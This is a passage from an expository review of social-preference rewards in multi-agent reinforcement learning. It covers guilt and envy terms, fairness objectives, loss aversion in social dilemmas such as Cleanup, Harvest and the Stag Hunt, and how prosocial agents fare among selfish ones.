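Here rᵢ(t) is the reward agent i receives from the environment at step t. The decay rate δ, between 0 and 1, is the product of the discount factor γ and a second parameter. The agent trains on its reward minus penalties for differences between traces:

rᵢ(t) − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

N is the number of agents. The published original has a misprint in the guilt term, and its appendix swaps α and β, but *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) restates the formula correctly.

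Suppose δ is 0.9, one agent eats an apple at step 1, and another eats one at step 2. At step 1 the traces are 1 and 0. At step 2 they are 0.9 and 1, so the difference has shrunk to 0.1.

Traces also change what α and β mean. In a one-step game, the penalty for being ahead applies once. With traces, it applies at every step the agent stays ahead, and an apple contributes 1 to the record at first, δ one step later, δ² the step after that, and so on. If δ is 0.96, these amounts add up to 25, so a β of 0.05 gives the same total penalty as a one-off β of 1.25. The best values Hughes and colleagues found, α = 5 and β = 0.05, are therefore not comparable with Fehr and Schmidt's estimates for people.

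### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested the two terms separately in Cleanup, where agents must stop collecting apples to clean a river, and Harvest, where overpicking stops regrowth. Each of the five agents could observe all five traces. The baseline was A3C, a standard learning algorithm in which 24 copies of each agent play in parallel and contribute to the same training. All agents could use the fining beam, which subtracts 1 from its user's reward and 50 from its target's.

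In Cleanup, when all five agents in a group had the guilt term, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and without fines the group earned a much higher total reward than the baseline. But this worked only when most of the group had the guilt term, and selfish agents could exploit those that did. The envy term did not increase cooperation in Cleanup.

The results in Harvest were nearly the reverse. The guilt term improved only slightly on the baseline when all five agents had it. The envy term improved on it much more, even when only one of the five had it. That agent fined the others when they overpicked, and they learned to leave enough apples for the field to regrow. The group's total reward rose much less than the number of apples eaten did, because the fines cancelled out much of the gain.

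The timing of the penalty mattered as much as its size. When Hughes and colleagues delivered the guilt penalty late in Cleanup, or the envy penalty late in Harvest, the benefit disappeared. A learner has trouble connecting defecting with harm that comes much later, but it doesn't need to if the penalty arrives with the gain from defecting.

Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference between the games to what an agent can do about each penalty. In Cleanup, an agent with the guilt term soon learns that cleaning is the fastest way to reduce the penalty, because it lets apples grow for those who are behind. In Harvest, the agent can only hold back, and it learns little from the penalty because its size depends on the layout of the apples, which changes quickly. Fines suit Harvest better, because they can discourage an agent from picking an apple at the exact time and place where it does damage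 but don't make cleaning a river more attractive.

Hughes and colleagues' appendix adds an argument about how many agents cooperate early in training. Suppose a defector earns 1 more than a cooperator in the short run, and a share q of a large group cooperates. Guilt reduces the defector's reward by βq, so cooperating is better only when βq exceeds 1. This requires many cooperators from the start, which they expect in Cleanup but not in Harvest. β must also be above 1, the range that Fehr and Schmidt ruled out for people. The same reasoning applies here, because cooperation helps nobody in the short run and an agent that cooperates only gives up its lead. The repeated penalties from the traces may explain why a β of 0.05 is enough.

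Envious agents have the most incentive to cooperate when few others do, because cooperators are then furthest behind and fine defectors most. As cooperation spreads, the fines decline and defecting becomes attractive again. The group settles at a mixture of cooperators and defectors, much as in Chicken. This argument assumes that the fines fall mainly on defectors. Hughes and colleagues give two reasons why they might. An agent that stays away from the agent issuing fines may also leave the apples alone, and agents that issue fines avoid fining each other for fear of retaliation.

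### Penalties for disappointing others

The guilt term applies to any lead, however the agent came by it. In everyday use, guilt is closer to the belief that one has let somebody down. Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, built a penalty on that idea. Their agent holds two beliefs: how likely the other agent is to cooperate, and how likely the other thinks it is to cooperate itself. From these it calculates φ, the reward the other expects. After the game it pays

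κ × max(0, φ − the other's actual reward),

where κ is the weight of the penalty.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that thinks both players expect mutual cooperation sets φ to 3. If it defects and leaves the other with 0, the penalty is 3κ and its reward is 5 − 3κ, so cooperating is better whenever κ is above 2/3. But if it thinks both expect defection, φ is 1, which is what the other gets when both defect. Neither is then penalised, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium however large κ is, and it confirms the low expectations that led to it.

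Nguyen and colleagues studied a Stag Hunt in which two players get 40 each if both hunt stag and 20 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 30 and the stag hunter 0. A player who joins another in hunting hare thus lowers the other's payoff by 10. Nguyen and colleagues showed that hunting stag together becomes the only pure-strategy equilibrium if the expectation φ is above 20 and κ is large enough. They used κ = 200, for which φ just over 20.1 suffices. In Skyrms's version, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other player does. Joining another hare hunter does not lower the other's payoff, so no value of κ removes the equilibrium in which both hunt hare.

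In simulations of the 40-20 game, agents cooperated more after 500 rounds if they kept updating their estimate of what the other agent expected than if they had the same penalty and a fixed estimate. The difference was greatest among pairs that began with little inclination to cooperate. Nguyen and colleagues also trained neural-network agents on a 4 × 4 grid with a moving stag and stationary hares. Selfish learners failed to cooperate wherever they started. Agents with the Fehr and Schmidt penalties did about as well as those with belief-based guilt when they started near the stag, but the belief-based agents learned to cooperate faster when they started near the hares. These belief-based agents were told after each episode whether each policy had been cooperative, and they knew the other agent's payoffs. Such information is hard to provide in other settings.

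A designer also has to choose the weight on such a penalty, usually by trial and error. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) tried instead to estimate it from data on 40 people who chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes for themselves and a partner, and rated their happiness every few rounds. The weight is the extra drop in happiness after a partner's bad result when the participant, rather than the partner, had made the choice. Their estimate was 1.118 with a standard error of 7.39, so the data don't show that the weight differs from zero.

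They then trained two agents to take turns choosing for both, with a penalty whenever a lottery left the partner below its expected value:

| Weight | Safe choices | Total reward | Gap between agents | Penalties paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 22.7 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 20.4 | 2.20 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 40% | 20.1 | 1.78 | 3.1 |
| 1.118 | 46% | 18.4 | 1.55 | 2.9 |

The last row comes closest to the people in the data, who made the safe choice 48 per cent of the time. But each row comes from a single training run, so the difference between weights of 1 and 1.118 could be due to chance.

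Much of the decline in total reward that accompanies greater equality in the table probably comes from counting the penalties in the totals. At a weight of 0.5, the agents behaved almost like selfish ones, yet the total fell by 2.3, close to the 2.1 they received in penalties. If the totals include penalties, adding them back gives 22.7, 22.5, 23.2 and 21.3, with no steady fall. Designers who want to know how much a preference term reduces performance should measure the original rewards, without the term.

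### Rewarding both the total and its distribution

Guilt and envy respond only to differences, not to how much the agents receive in total. Wei and colleagues combined concern for others' rewards with concern for equality in one formula. For two agents it is

(w × own rewardᵖ + (1 − w) × other's rewardᵖ)^(1/p).

Here w is the weight on the agent's own reward, and p sets the strength of the preference for equality. At p = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted sum. As p falls, the smaller of the two rewards counts for more. Wei and colleagues apply the formula to each agent's expected future rewards, whereas the traces of Hughes and colleagues are computed from past rewards.

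In Cleanup they used w = 0.3 and p = 0.2. With these values, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes:

| Own action, other's action | Original payoffs | Value to the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 0.84 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 0.01 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1 |

This is again a Stag Hunt, but one in which cooperating carries very little risk. An agent should cooperate if it thinks the other is more than about 5 per cent likely to do so. Exploiting a cooperator is worth almost nothing, and being exploited is nearly as good as mutual defection, because the agent also values what the other receives.

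Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time. Both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs with the combined reward and in two of ten with inequity aversion. Selfish pairs, and pairs trained on the average of both rewards, always ended up with one cleaner and one free rider.

| Training reward | Total reward per step | Equality of reward | Equality of cleaning |
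| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combined | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Average of both | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 |

On the equality scales, 1 means an even division and 0 means that one agent gets all the reward or does all the cleaning. Agents that cared only about the total had the least equal rewards. The advantage was smaller with ordinary cleaning beams, where both agents cleaned in six out of ten runs, compared with three for inequity aversion.

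Increasing only the weight agents gave to the other agent's reward made them clean more, but at the extreme both measures of equality collapsed. Strengthening only their preference for equality divided the cleaning and the apples more evenly without changing the total amount of cleaning.

In Harvest, the preference for equality made little difference. Agents with the combined reward earned 0.72 per step, against 0.43 for those with inequity aversion. The selfish pairs were the most equal, with an equality score of 0.99, but they still stripped the field of apples and earned a total of only 0.49. These figures come from a single random seed. The agents with the combined reward also tended not to punish free riders.

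Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, reach a similar compromise with logarithms. Each agent maximises the logarithm of its own payoff plus a weight times the logarithms of the others' payoffs. When the weight is 1, this is equivalent to maximising the product of all payoffs, known as proportional fairness. Doubling one agent's payoff then only makes up for halving another's, so a group can't do well by leaving an agent with almost nothing.

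They also derive the weight that makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium:

(log T − log R)/(log R − log S)

R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, T the exploiter's payoff and S the exploited player's. All payoffs must be positive, so a designer has to raise the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs before using the formula. Adding 1 to each gives 6, 4, 2 and 1. Cooperating with a cooperator then becomes worthwhile at a weight of 0.29 and cooperating with a defector at 0.63, so the game is a Stag Hunt between these weights. Adding 10 instead gives 15, 13, 11 and 10. This moves the first threshold to 0.55 and the second to 0.31, so the game between them is Chicken. Adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change what selfish players choose, but under this objective it can change which dilemma the agents face.

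Xu and colleagues trained seven agents in Cleanup. With a weight of 1, groups ate about 120 apples per episode under proportional fairness and about 40 when they maximised the plain total. In the plain-total groups, only two agents picked apples while the others cleaned or did nothing, and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, was close to 0.8. Proportional fairness probably produced more apples partly because its logarithm scales down the noisy signal from other agents' rewards, which makes shared rewards hard to learn from. Proportional fairness did best with a weight of 0.7 and worst with a weight of 1.

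Xu and colleagues acknowledge that apples were too plentiful for seven agents to put much pressure on the supply, and that newer algorithms might improve the results for the plain total. They have no proof that their method converges.

### Making the better-off worse off

The gap between two agents' rewards can close because the agent with less gains or because the agent with more loses. Hughes and colleagues built a game called Take apples to isolate the second case, known as levelling down. Two agents occupy separate rooms, and the left room has twice as many apples as the right. The right agent can press a button that destroys any apples the left agent has not yet collected, but it gains nothing by doing so.

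Selfish agents never pressed the button. Agents with the envy term did, as the formula predicts for any α above zero. Suppose the left agent starts with 20 apples and the right agent with 10. If the right agent waits until the left has eaten 10 and then presses, both finish with 10. The right agent's own reward is unchanged and its envy penalty falls from 10α to zero, while the group's total drops from 30 to 20. This outcome is perfect by the formula's standard, although one agent is worse off and neither is better off.

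The guilt term led to different behaviour in two companion games. In Give apples, the richer agent can add apples to the other room without losing any reward. In Dictate apples, one agent has all the apples and can send the other any it has not eaten. Agents with the guilt term gave apples significantly more often than selfish agents did, even in Dictate apples, where giving could only reduce their own reward. In a one-step game, an agent with β below 1 never destroys its own payoff just to reduce its lead, because each unit it gave up would reduce the guilt penalty by less than one unit. Smoothed traces can weaken this safeguard, because the repeated penalties for an apple may add up to more than the reward from it.

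A player's willingness to destroy another's payoff can still be useful as a threat. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Fehr and Schmidt show that a second player with envy weight α rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α), which is 20 per cent at α = 1/3 and 30 per cent at α = 0.75. A proposer who expects this offers more, so the second player may never have to carry out the threat. In the experiments they collected, 71 per cent of 875 offers were between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum, and fewer than 4 per cent were below 20 per cent.

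The fines in Harvest worked in a similar way, although the agents kept giving up reward to impose them. In these cases, unlike in Take apples, the target can avoid the loss by changing its behaviour. The left agent in Take apples has done nothing wrong and has no way to appease the other agent. The envy penalty is the same in both situations, so the game determines whether it protects a shared resource or merely destroys reward.

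Competition can make the penalty irrelevant. Fehr and Schmidt prove that if nine proposers make offers to one responder, who can accept only the highest, the responder ends up with everything, whatever the values of α and β. No proposer can prevent the inequality alone, so each has reason to outbid the others. Experiments in four countries reached this outcome within about six rounds.

Levelling down is most damaging when agents differ in ways they can't change. Demir and colleagues trained groups of ten in a version of Harvest in which five agents received 0.5 per apple and five received 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low-reward agents incurred such heavy envy penalties that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. Agents in this version can also fire a beam that removes whichever agent it hits for 25 steps. With the SVO penalty of McKee and colleagues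 and a 45° target, both types fired equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues infer that low-reward agents were singling out high-reward agents to narrow the reward gap.

A variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma shows how comparing raw rewards can go wrong. One prisoner has a previous conviction, which adds five years to their sentence in every outcome. If this prisoner defects while the other cooperates, the defector serves five years and the cooperator serves three. Because the defector's sentence is longer, the formula penalises the defector for envy and the exploited cooperator for guilt.

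To fix this, Demir and colleagues measure each agent's trace on a scale from the lowest to the highest value it has had so far. In the example, the exploiter now scores 1 and its victim 0. They also used adjustable weights for each agent and traces learned only from agents within view. Groups trained with all three changes earned more in Harvest with unequal apple rewards, and the targeted attacks disappeared. But the rescaling also removes lasting disadvantage from the comparison. An agent that gets a third as much as another for the same apples counts as equally well off when both are at the top of their own ranges. That may be what the designer wants if the difference comes from the agents' abilities, but if it comes from an unfair allocation, the penalty no longer gives any agent a reason to correct it.

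## Loss-averse rewards

Inequity aversion measures an agent's reward against what others receive. Loss aversion measures it against a reference point, which may be the agent's usual reward, the reward it expected, or an amount it could have had for certain. Rewards below the reference point count as losses, and the agent weights them more heavily than gains of the same size. In the simplest form, an agent that receives x and has reference point r trains on

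v(x) = x − r if x ≥ r, and −η(r − x) if x < r.

When η = 1, losses and gains relative to the reference point count equally. When η = 2, a loss of 1 counts as much as a gain of 2.

Loss aversion comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose between gambles. The theory also holds that each extra unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before, and that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) uses a loss coefficient of 2.25 and an exponent of 0.88 on both gains and losses, which are typical estimates for people.

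The formula doesn't refer to other agents, so loss aversion is not in itself an other-regarding preference, but it is closely related to the envy term. Adding the constant r to v(x) gives x − (η − 1) × max(r − x, 0), which ranks choices the same way as v(x). If another agent's reward replaces r, this becomes Fehr and Schmidt's formula for two players, with α = η − 1 and no guilt term. Researchers use "loss aversion" for both versions, so readers have to check whose reward sets the reference point.

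### Why defection stays dominant

For any fixed reference point and any positive η, a higher reward has a higher value. Loss aversion therefore can't change the ranking of outcomes that are certain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a reference point of 3 and η = 2 turn the payoffs into 2, 0, −4 and −6. Defecting is still better than cooperating, whether the other player cooperates (2 rather than 0) or defects (−4 rather than −6).

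Loss aversion matters only when an agent has to add up several payoffs, across possible outcomes or across rounds. It can then help or hinder cooperation, depending on the reference point. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, players choose between permanent defection and the cooperative trigger strategy. With η = 1, a player should choose the cooperative strategy if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. With η = 2 and a reference point of 3, this threshold falls to 33 per cent, because every round of mutual defection counts as a loss. If η is still 2 but the players are used to mutual defection and the reference point is 1, the only loss comes from cooperating in the first round and getting 0, and the threshold rises to 67 per cent.

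### Risk in the Stag Hunt

In Skyrms's Stag Hunt (4 each for hunting stag together, 0 for hunting it alone, 3 for hare), hunting hare pays 3 for certain, which makes 3 a natural reference point. Hunting stag together is then a gain of 1, and hunting it alone is a loss of 3 with weight η. A player should hunt stag only if the probability that its partner will do so exceeds

3η/(1 + 3η).

The threshold is 3/4 at η = 1, 6/7 at η = 2 and 0.87 at the human estimate of η = 2.25. An envy term of α = 1 gives the same threshold as η = 2, because the partner who deserts to hunt hare gets 3.

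A reference point of 3 is the worst case for cooperation. If the reference point is 0, no outcome is a loss. If it is 4, no outcome is a gain, so η multiplies all outcomes equally. In both cases the threshold stays at 3/4, and in the simple formula no reference point gives a lower one.

The exponent of 0.88 can lower this threshold slightly. A player with a reference point of 4 loses 1 for certain by hunting hare and risks losing 4 by hunting stag. The exponent makes the larger loss only 3.4 times as bad as the smaller one, so the player should hunt stag if the chance of success is above 70 per cent (ignoring the distortion of probabilities). *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) describes the same tendency in people who share a resource. They treat a required cut in their catch as a sure loss, and they take risks when facing losses. A designer who used past harvests as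 the reference point might therefore encourage agents to gamble with the stock.

Other kinds of risk aversion also favour hare. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Price of Paranoia* that an agent penalised for variation in its returns needs more confidence in its partner before it hunts stag, because only the payoff from stag varies. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents with different degrees of risk aversion on a 9 × 9 grid, where hare was worth 2 instead of 3. The most risk-averse pairs settled on hare and earned a team return of about 20, while the least risk-averse settled on stag and earned about 60.

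When a partner sometimes departed from its trained policy, the hare hunters kept a larger share of their return than the stag hunters did. But the stag hunters would have to lose two thirds of their return before they earned less than the hare hunters. *Learning Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games* (2023) takes the opposite approach and gives agents a bonus for seeking risk, so that they give more weight to the reward from a successful stag hunt.

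### Withdrawing from shared ventures

A loss-averse agent may avoid interacting with others altogether. In *Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Network Aggregative Markov Games*, Ghaemi, Kebriaei and colleagues (2024) trained four agents that each chose how much to interact with the others, at level 0, 1 or 2. Level 0 gave a safe reward of about 0.5. At higher levels, an agent could gain or lose much more, in proportion to its own level and the average level of the others. Over eight runs per condition, agents with a higher loss coefficient chose level 0 more often.

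These agents also distorted probabilities, so the comparison with neutral agents doesn't isolate loss aversion. A better test is the condition in which one agent had a coefficient of 3.2 and the others 2.6. But avoiding the others is not the same as defecting in this study, because Ghaemi and colleagues drew the numbers that determined gains and losses at random, with negative values as likely as positive ones, so involvement had no built-in benefit for the group.

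Withdrawal can even help when agents overuse a shared resource. In *Resource Sharing Games with Failures and Heterogeneous Risk Attitudes*, Hota, Garg and Sundaram analysed players who invest in a resource that becomes more likely to fail as total investment rises. If it fails, they lose what they put in. More loss-averse players invest less in equilibrium, and sufficiently loss-averse players invest nothing.

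A small case shows what this does to earnings. Two players invest in a resource whose probability of failure equals their total investment, and which otherwise pays each a profit equal to its own investment. The equilibria are as follows, with earnings in the original units, without the extra weight on losses:

| Loss aversion (η) | Investments | Chance of failure | Expected earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
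| 1 and 1 | 0.17 and 0.17 | 33% | 0.056 and 0.056 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.11 and 0.11 | 22% | 0.062 and 0.062 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.25 and 0 | 25% | 0.125 and 0 |

Neutral players invest too much, because each ignores the risk it creates for the other. When both are loss-averse, they invest less and both earn more. If only one player is strongly loss-averse, that player leaves, and the other invests more and takes everything. This pair still has the highest total earnings of the three pairings.

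The last two pairs have the same average η, but the resource is more likely to fail when the players differ. Hota, Garg and Sundaram (2016), in *Fragility of the commons under prospect-theoretic risk attitudes*, found that differences in loss aversion always make failure more likely than it is among identical players with the same average.

### The Battle of the Exes

These results concern equilibria. Experiments that train loss-averse agents to cooperate or coordinate are few and small, and none of those described below isolates the effect of weighting an agent's own losses more heavily.

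*Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners* (Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla, 2020) uses a game called the Battle of the Exes. Two agents start at equal distances from two spots, one with a high reward and one with a low reward. If they go to different spots, each collects the reward there. If they go to the same spot, neither gets anything. In the static ("ballistic") version, the agents commit to a spot before they move. In the dynamic version, they can change direction until one of them reaches a spot. When the game repeats, a pair can settle into fixed roles, where the same agent always gets the high reward, or the two can take turns.

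Each agent trained on

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α × max(0, Rⱼ − Rᵢ) − β × max(0, Rᵢ − Rⱼ),

where r is its reward in the current episode and R is the sum of an agent's last two rewards. The reference point is therefore the partner's recent reward, not the agent's own. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla call the case with β = 0 "pure loss aversion", but it is the envy term of Hughes and colleagues with a shorter memory.

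The experimenters trained 100 pairs for 10,000 episodes and measured fairness, the number of high rewards for the less successful agent divided by the number for the more successful one. When α rose from 0 to 0.5, pairs became fair sooner in both versions, and fairness moved towards its maximum of 1. Without the penalty, agents in the static version could always learn to take turns, but only if the discount factor was above 0.995 and they trained for more than 100,000 episodes, whereas people needed about 25. In the dynamic version, agents without the penalty learned to keep changing direction and put off the decision indefinitely, so the experimenters had to limit the length of an episode.

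Suppose the high reward is 2 and the low reward is 1. If the roles are fixed, the agents' totals over two episodes are 4 and 2. At α = 0.5, the agent with less incurs a penalty of 1, which cancels its reward. It then loses nothing by competing for the high-reward role, even if both agents end up with zero. If the agents take turns, both totals are 3 and there is no penalty.

If the reference point were instead the agent's own average reward, taking turns would seem worse than a fixed role. An agent that always received 1 would have an average of 1 and record no loss. If an agent took turns, its reward would alternate between 0.5 above and 0.5 below its average of 1.5, and at η = 2 these differences are worth 0.5 and −1. The experiment supports envy as a way to produce turn-taking, but it provides little evidence about loss aversion in the sense of prospect theory.

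The fairness measure is also limited, because a high score doesn't guarantee that a pair did well. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla give a score of 1 to a pair in which neither agent gets the high reward, and they don't report total reward. They mention that some pairs tied forever, possibly because training was too short.

### Status-quo loss

*Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) adds a "status-quo loss", a term that makes an agent learn as though the last pair of actions would repeat for 1 to 10 more rounds. Despite the similar name, this is different from loss aversion, because "loss" here has its machine-learning meaning of a quantity that training tries to reduce, not a loss of reward.

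In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays −1 each and mutual defection −2, while an exploiter gets 0 and its victim −3. With a discount factor of 0.96, ten more rounds of being exploited are worth about −25 to the victim, compared with about −17 for ten rounds of mutual defection. The victim quickly switches to defection, so the exploiter's advantage doesn't last. As exploitation becomes rare, the agents mostly compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and they learn to prefer cooperation.

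Over 20 runs, agents with this term averaged −1.0 per round, the score for full cooperation, while selfish learners averaged −2.0. The agents also coordinated almost perfectly in a repeated Stag Hunt. In the Coin Game, where an agent loses 2 points when the other agent takes a coin of its colour, they took almost only coins of their own colour.

The term gives no weight to the partner's reward, and the agents behave accordingly. When Badjatiya and colleagues trained one of them in the Coin Game, it learned to defect both against a partner that always defected and against one that always cooperated. Its cooperation therefore depends on a partner that stops cooperating when exploited.

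### Prospect-theory agents in small games

Waldner and colleagues used the full version of prospect theory to model people rather than to design AI agents. They paired prospect-theory agents with each other and with ordinary reward maximisers in seven two-player games. Some prospect-theory agents knew the payoffs from the start and others had to learn. The reference point was a running average of the agent's own rewards, the reward it expected, or a running average of its opponent's rewards. In the last case, the agent again compares its rewards with another agent's.

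In the Prisoner's Dilemma, nearly every pair settled on mutual defection, as the ranking argument predicts. The two exceptions both involved prospect-theory agents that learned. In one, such an agent cooperated about 10 per cent of the time against a fully informed opponent. Waldner and colleagues could not explain either exception.

The one-off Stag Hunt results seem to contradict the argument that loss aversion favours hare. Pairs of ordinary reward maximisers always settled on hare, while most pairs that included a prospect-theory agent settled on stag. But when the reference point was the expected reward, two prospect-theory learners mixed stag and hare evenly, and a prospect-theory learner paired with a reward maximiser settled on hare.

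Loss aversion is an unlikely explanation for the stag hunting, because prospect theory changed at most about 0.4 per cent of the learners' choices in this game. Unlike the reward maximisers, the learners based on prospect theory also tracked what their opponents were likely to do and learned a separate value for each combination of actions. That alone could have helped them find the better equilibrium.

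Loss aversion produced no sign of fairness in the Battle of the Sexes, which has the same structure as the static Battle of the Exes. With either running average as the reference point, prospect-theory learners in the one-off game conceded to other learners about 90 per cent of the time. In the remaining rounds they tried for their preferred outcome and usually got nothing. Waldner and colleagues attribute this to diminishing sensitivity, arguing that the learned values were so far above the reference point that the difference between conceding and holding out looked small.

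## Caring agents among selfish ones

In most of the experiments described so far, one designer trained the whole group and gave every agent the same objective. When agents work for different owners, each owner chooses only its own agent's objective, so some agents may have a social preference term while others have none.

### How a selfish agent exploits a prosocial one

Suppose a selfish agent meets an agent with a prosocial weight of λ = 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The selfish agent defects. The prosocial agent's objective is its own payoff plus λW, where W is the pair's total payoff, including its own. Against a defector, cooperating scores 0 + 5 = 5 and defecting scores 1 + 2 = 3, so the prosocial agent cooperates. It gets a payoff of 0, and the selfish agent gets 5. More training doesn't help, because it only reinforces the prosocial agent's cooperation.

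An agent with a guilt term is harder to exploit. With β = 0.6 and no envy term, it cooperates only if it thinks its partner is more than 50 per cent likely to cooperate. Once it has learned that its partner always defects, it defects too, and both get a payoff of 1.

Competition between owners can then drive out the cooperators. Suppose agents meet at random in a large population where a share x always cooperates and the rest always defect. Cooperators average 3x and defectors 1 + 4x, so defectors earn more at every x. When 90 per cent cooperate, defectors earn 4.6 and cooperators 2.7. If owners copy the agents that earn more, cooperators become rarer until everyone defects, and the population's average payoff falls from 2.9 to 1.

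Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated this kind of copying. Three large language models (LLMs) each wrote strategies for repeated group games and then turned them into code. The models were instructed to be altruistic or prosocial for some strategies and selfish or opportunistic for others. In a population of 512 simulated users, those who earned less tended to adopt the model and attitude of those who earned more. In the larger groups, the populations became mostly selfish and total payoffs were low.

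Group size matters because of how the games divide the benefits. In the public goods game, a contributor gives up 1 and the group shares 2 equally, so the contributor gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Higher stakes also favour defectors under this imitation rule. In simulations in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), unconditional defectors coexisted with cooperative strategies when payoffs were tiny but invaded them when payoffs were larger.

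Selection doesn't always work against cooperation. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which LLM agents played a repeated donation game for ten generations. The better-earning half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and did not reliably rise among those built on Gemini 1.5. The design could not separate the effect of selection from any tendency of the models to shift in one direction when they wrote new strategies.

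### Groups with varied preferences

McKee and colleagues trained 80 populations with varied SVO angles in each of two games and compared them with 12 uniform ones. Each population had 30 agents, five of which played in each episode. The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest where apples grow in separate patches and a patch dies when an agent eats its last apple. The standard deviation of the angles in a varied population was between 5.6° and 11.3°. On the equality scale below, 1 means equal rewards.

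| Population | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Varied, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

In Cleanup, the varied 75° populations earned the most, and their rewards were the most evenly distributed. In HarvestPatch, the uniform 90° populations earned more in total, but a few agents received most of it. In both games, the median agent earned more in varied populations (27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup).

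These results don't show that variety caused the improvement. Uniform and varied populations share only one average angle, 45°, where the differences are small compared with the variation between populations. McKee and colleagues trained no uniform 75° populations, so the 75° results may reflect the angle itself. A 90° agent is penalized least when others get reward and it gets none, so nobody in a uniform 90° population prefers to eat the apples. Among the varied populations, a wider spread of angles slightly raised the median reward in HarvestPatch when the average angle was high, but it had no clear effect in Cleanup.

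The experiment gives better evidence about the range of behaviour. McKee and colleagues examined one varied 75° population in each game over 100 episodes. In Cleanup, agents cleaned about 1.7 more units of waste per episode for each additional degree, and those with higher angles left for the river while they could still see apples. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher angles stayed further from others and more often spared the last apple in a patch. In the uniform 90° populations, by contrast, agents specialised, and most worked for the group while a few collected the reward.

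None of this tests exploitation by selfish agents, because a population with an average of 75° has hardly any members below 50°. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes a sharper contrast between groups of LLM agents that shared a fishery and started out all altruistic, all selfish, or half of each. The mixed groups did not consistently do best, and altruistic groups sometimes caught so little that they starved.

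### Unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot

The benchmark Melting Pot measures how well agents perform with partners they did not train with. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) trained agents with three learning algorithms, each in a selfish and a prosocial version. The prosocial agents maximised the group's average reward, weighting every agent's reward equally. The objective "own payoff + λW", where W is the group's total reward, gives an agent's own reward extra weight, so it approaches equal weighting only when λ is very large. Leibo and colleagues then placed the trained agents among unfamiliar bots, with no further learning.

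The table gives the average reward of the tested agents, as a range across the three algorithms. In this eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, agents walk around collecting "cooperate" or "defect" tokens, which determine their moves when they meet.

| Game and partners | Selfish training | Prosocial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commons Harvest, training partners | 16 | 51–66 |
| Commons Harvest, two overharvesting bots | 16 | 16–25 |
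| Commons Harvest, six overharvesting bots | 16–17 | 6–13 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, training partners | 7 | 19–23 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, two defecting bots | 7 | 6–7 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, seven cooperating bots | 21–31 | 6 |

Among themselves, the prosocial agents earned about three times as much as the selfish ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two defectors in a group of eight were enough to eliminate that advantage. Leibo and colleagues attribute such losses to training, in which prosocial agents learn only to cooperate with one another, leaving them open to exploitation by defectors later. But exploitation can't fully explain the losses, since the prosocial agents also earned little among cooperating bots. They had apparently learned to cooperate with particular partners rather than with cooperators in general.

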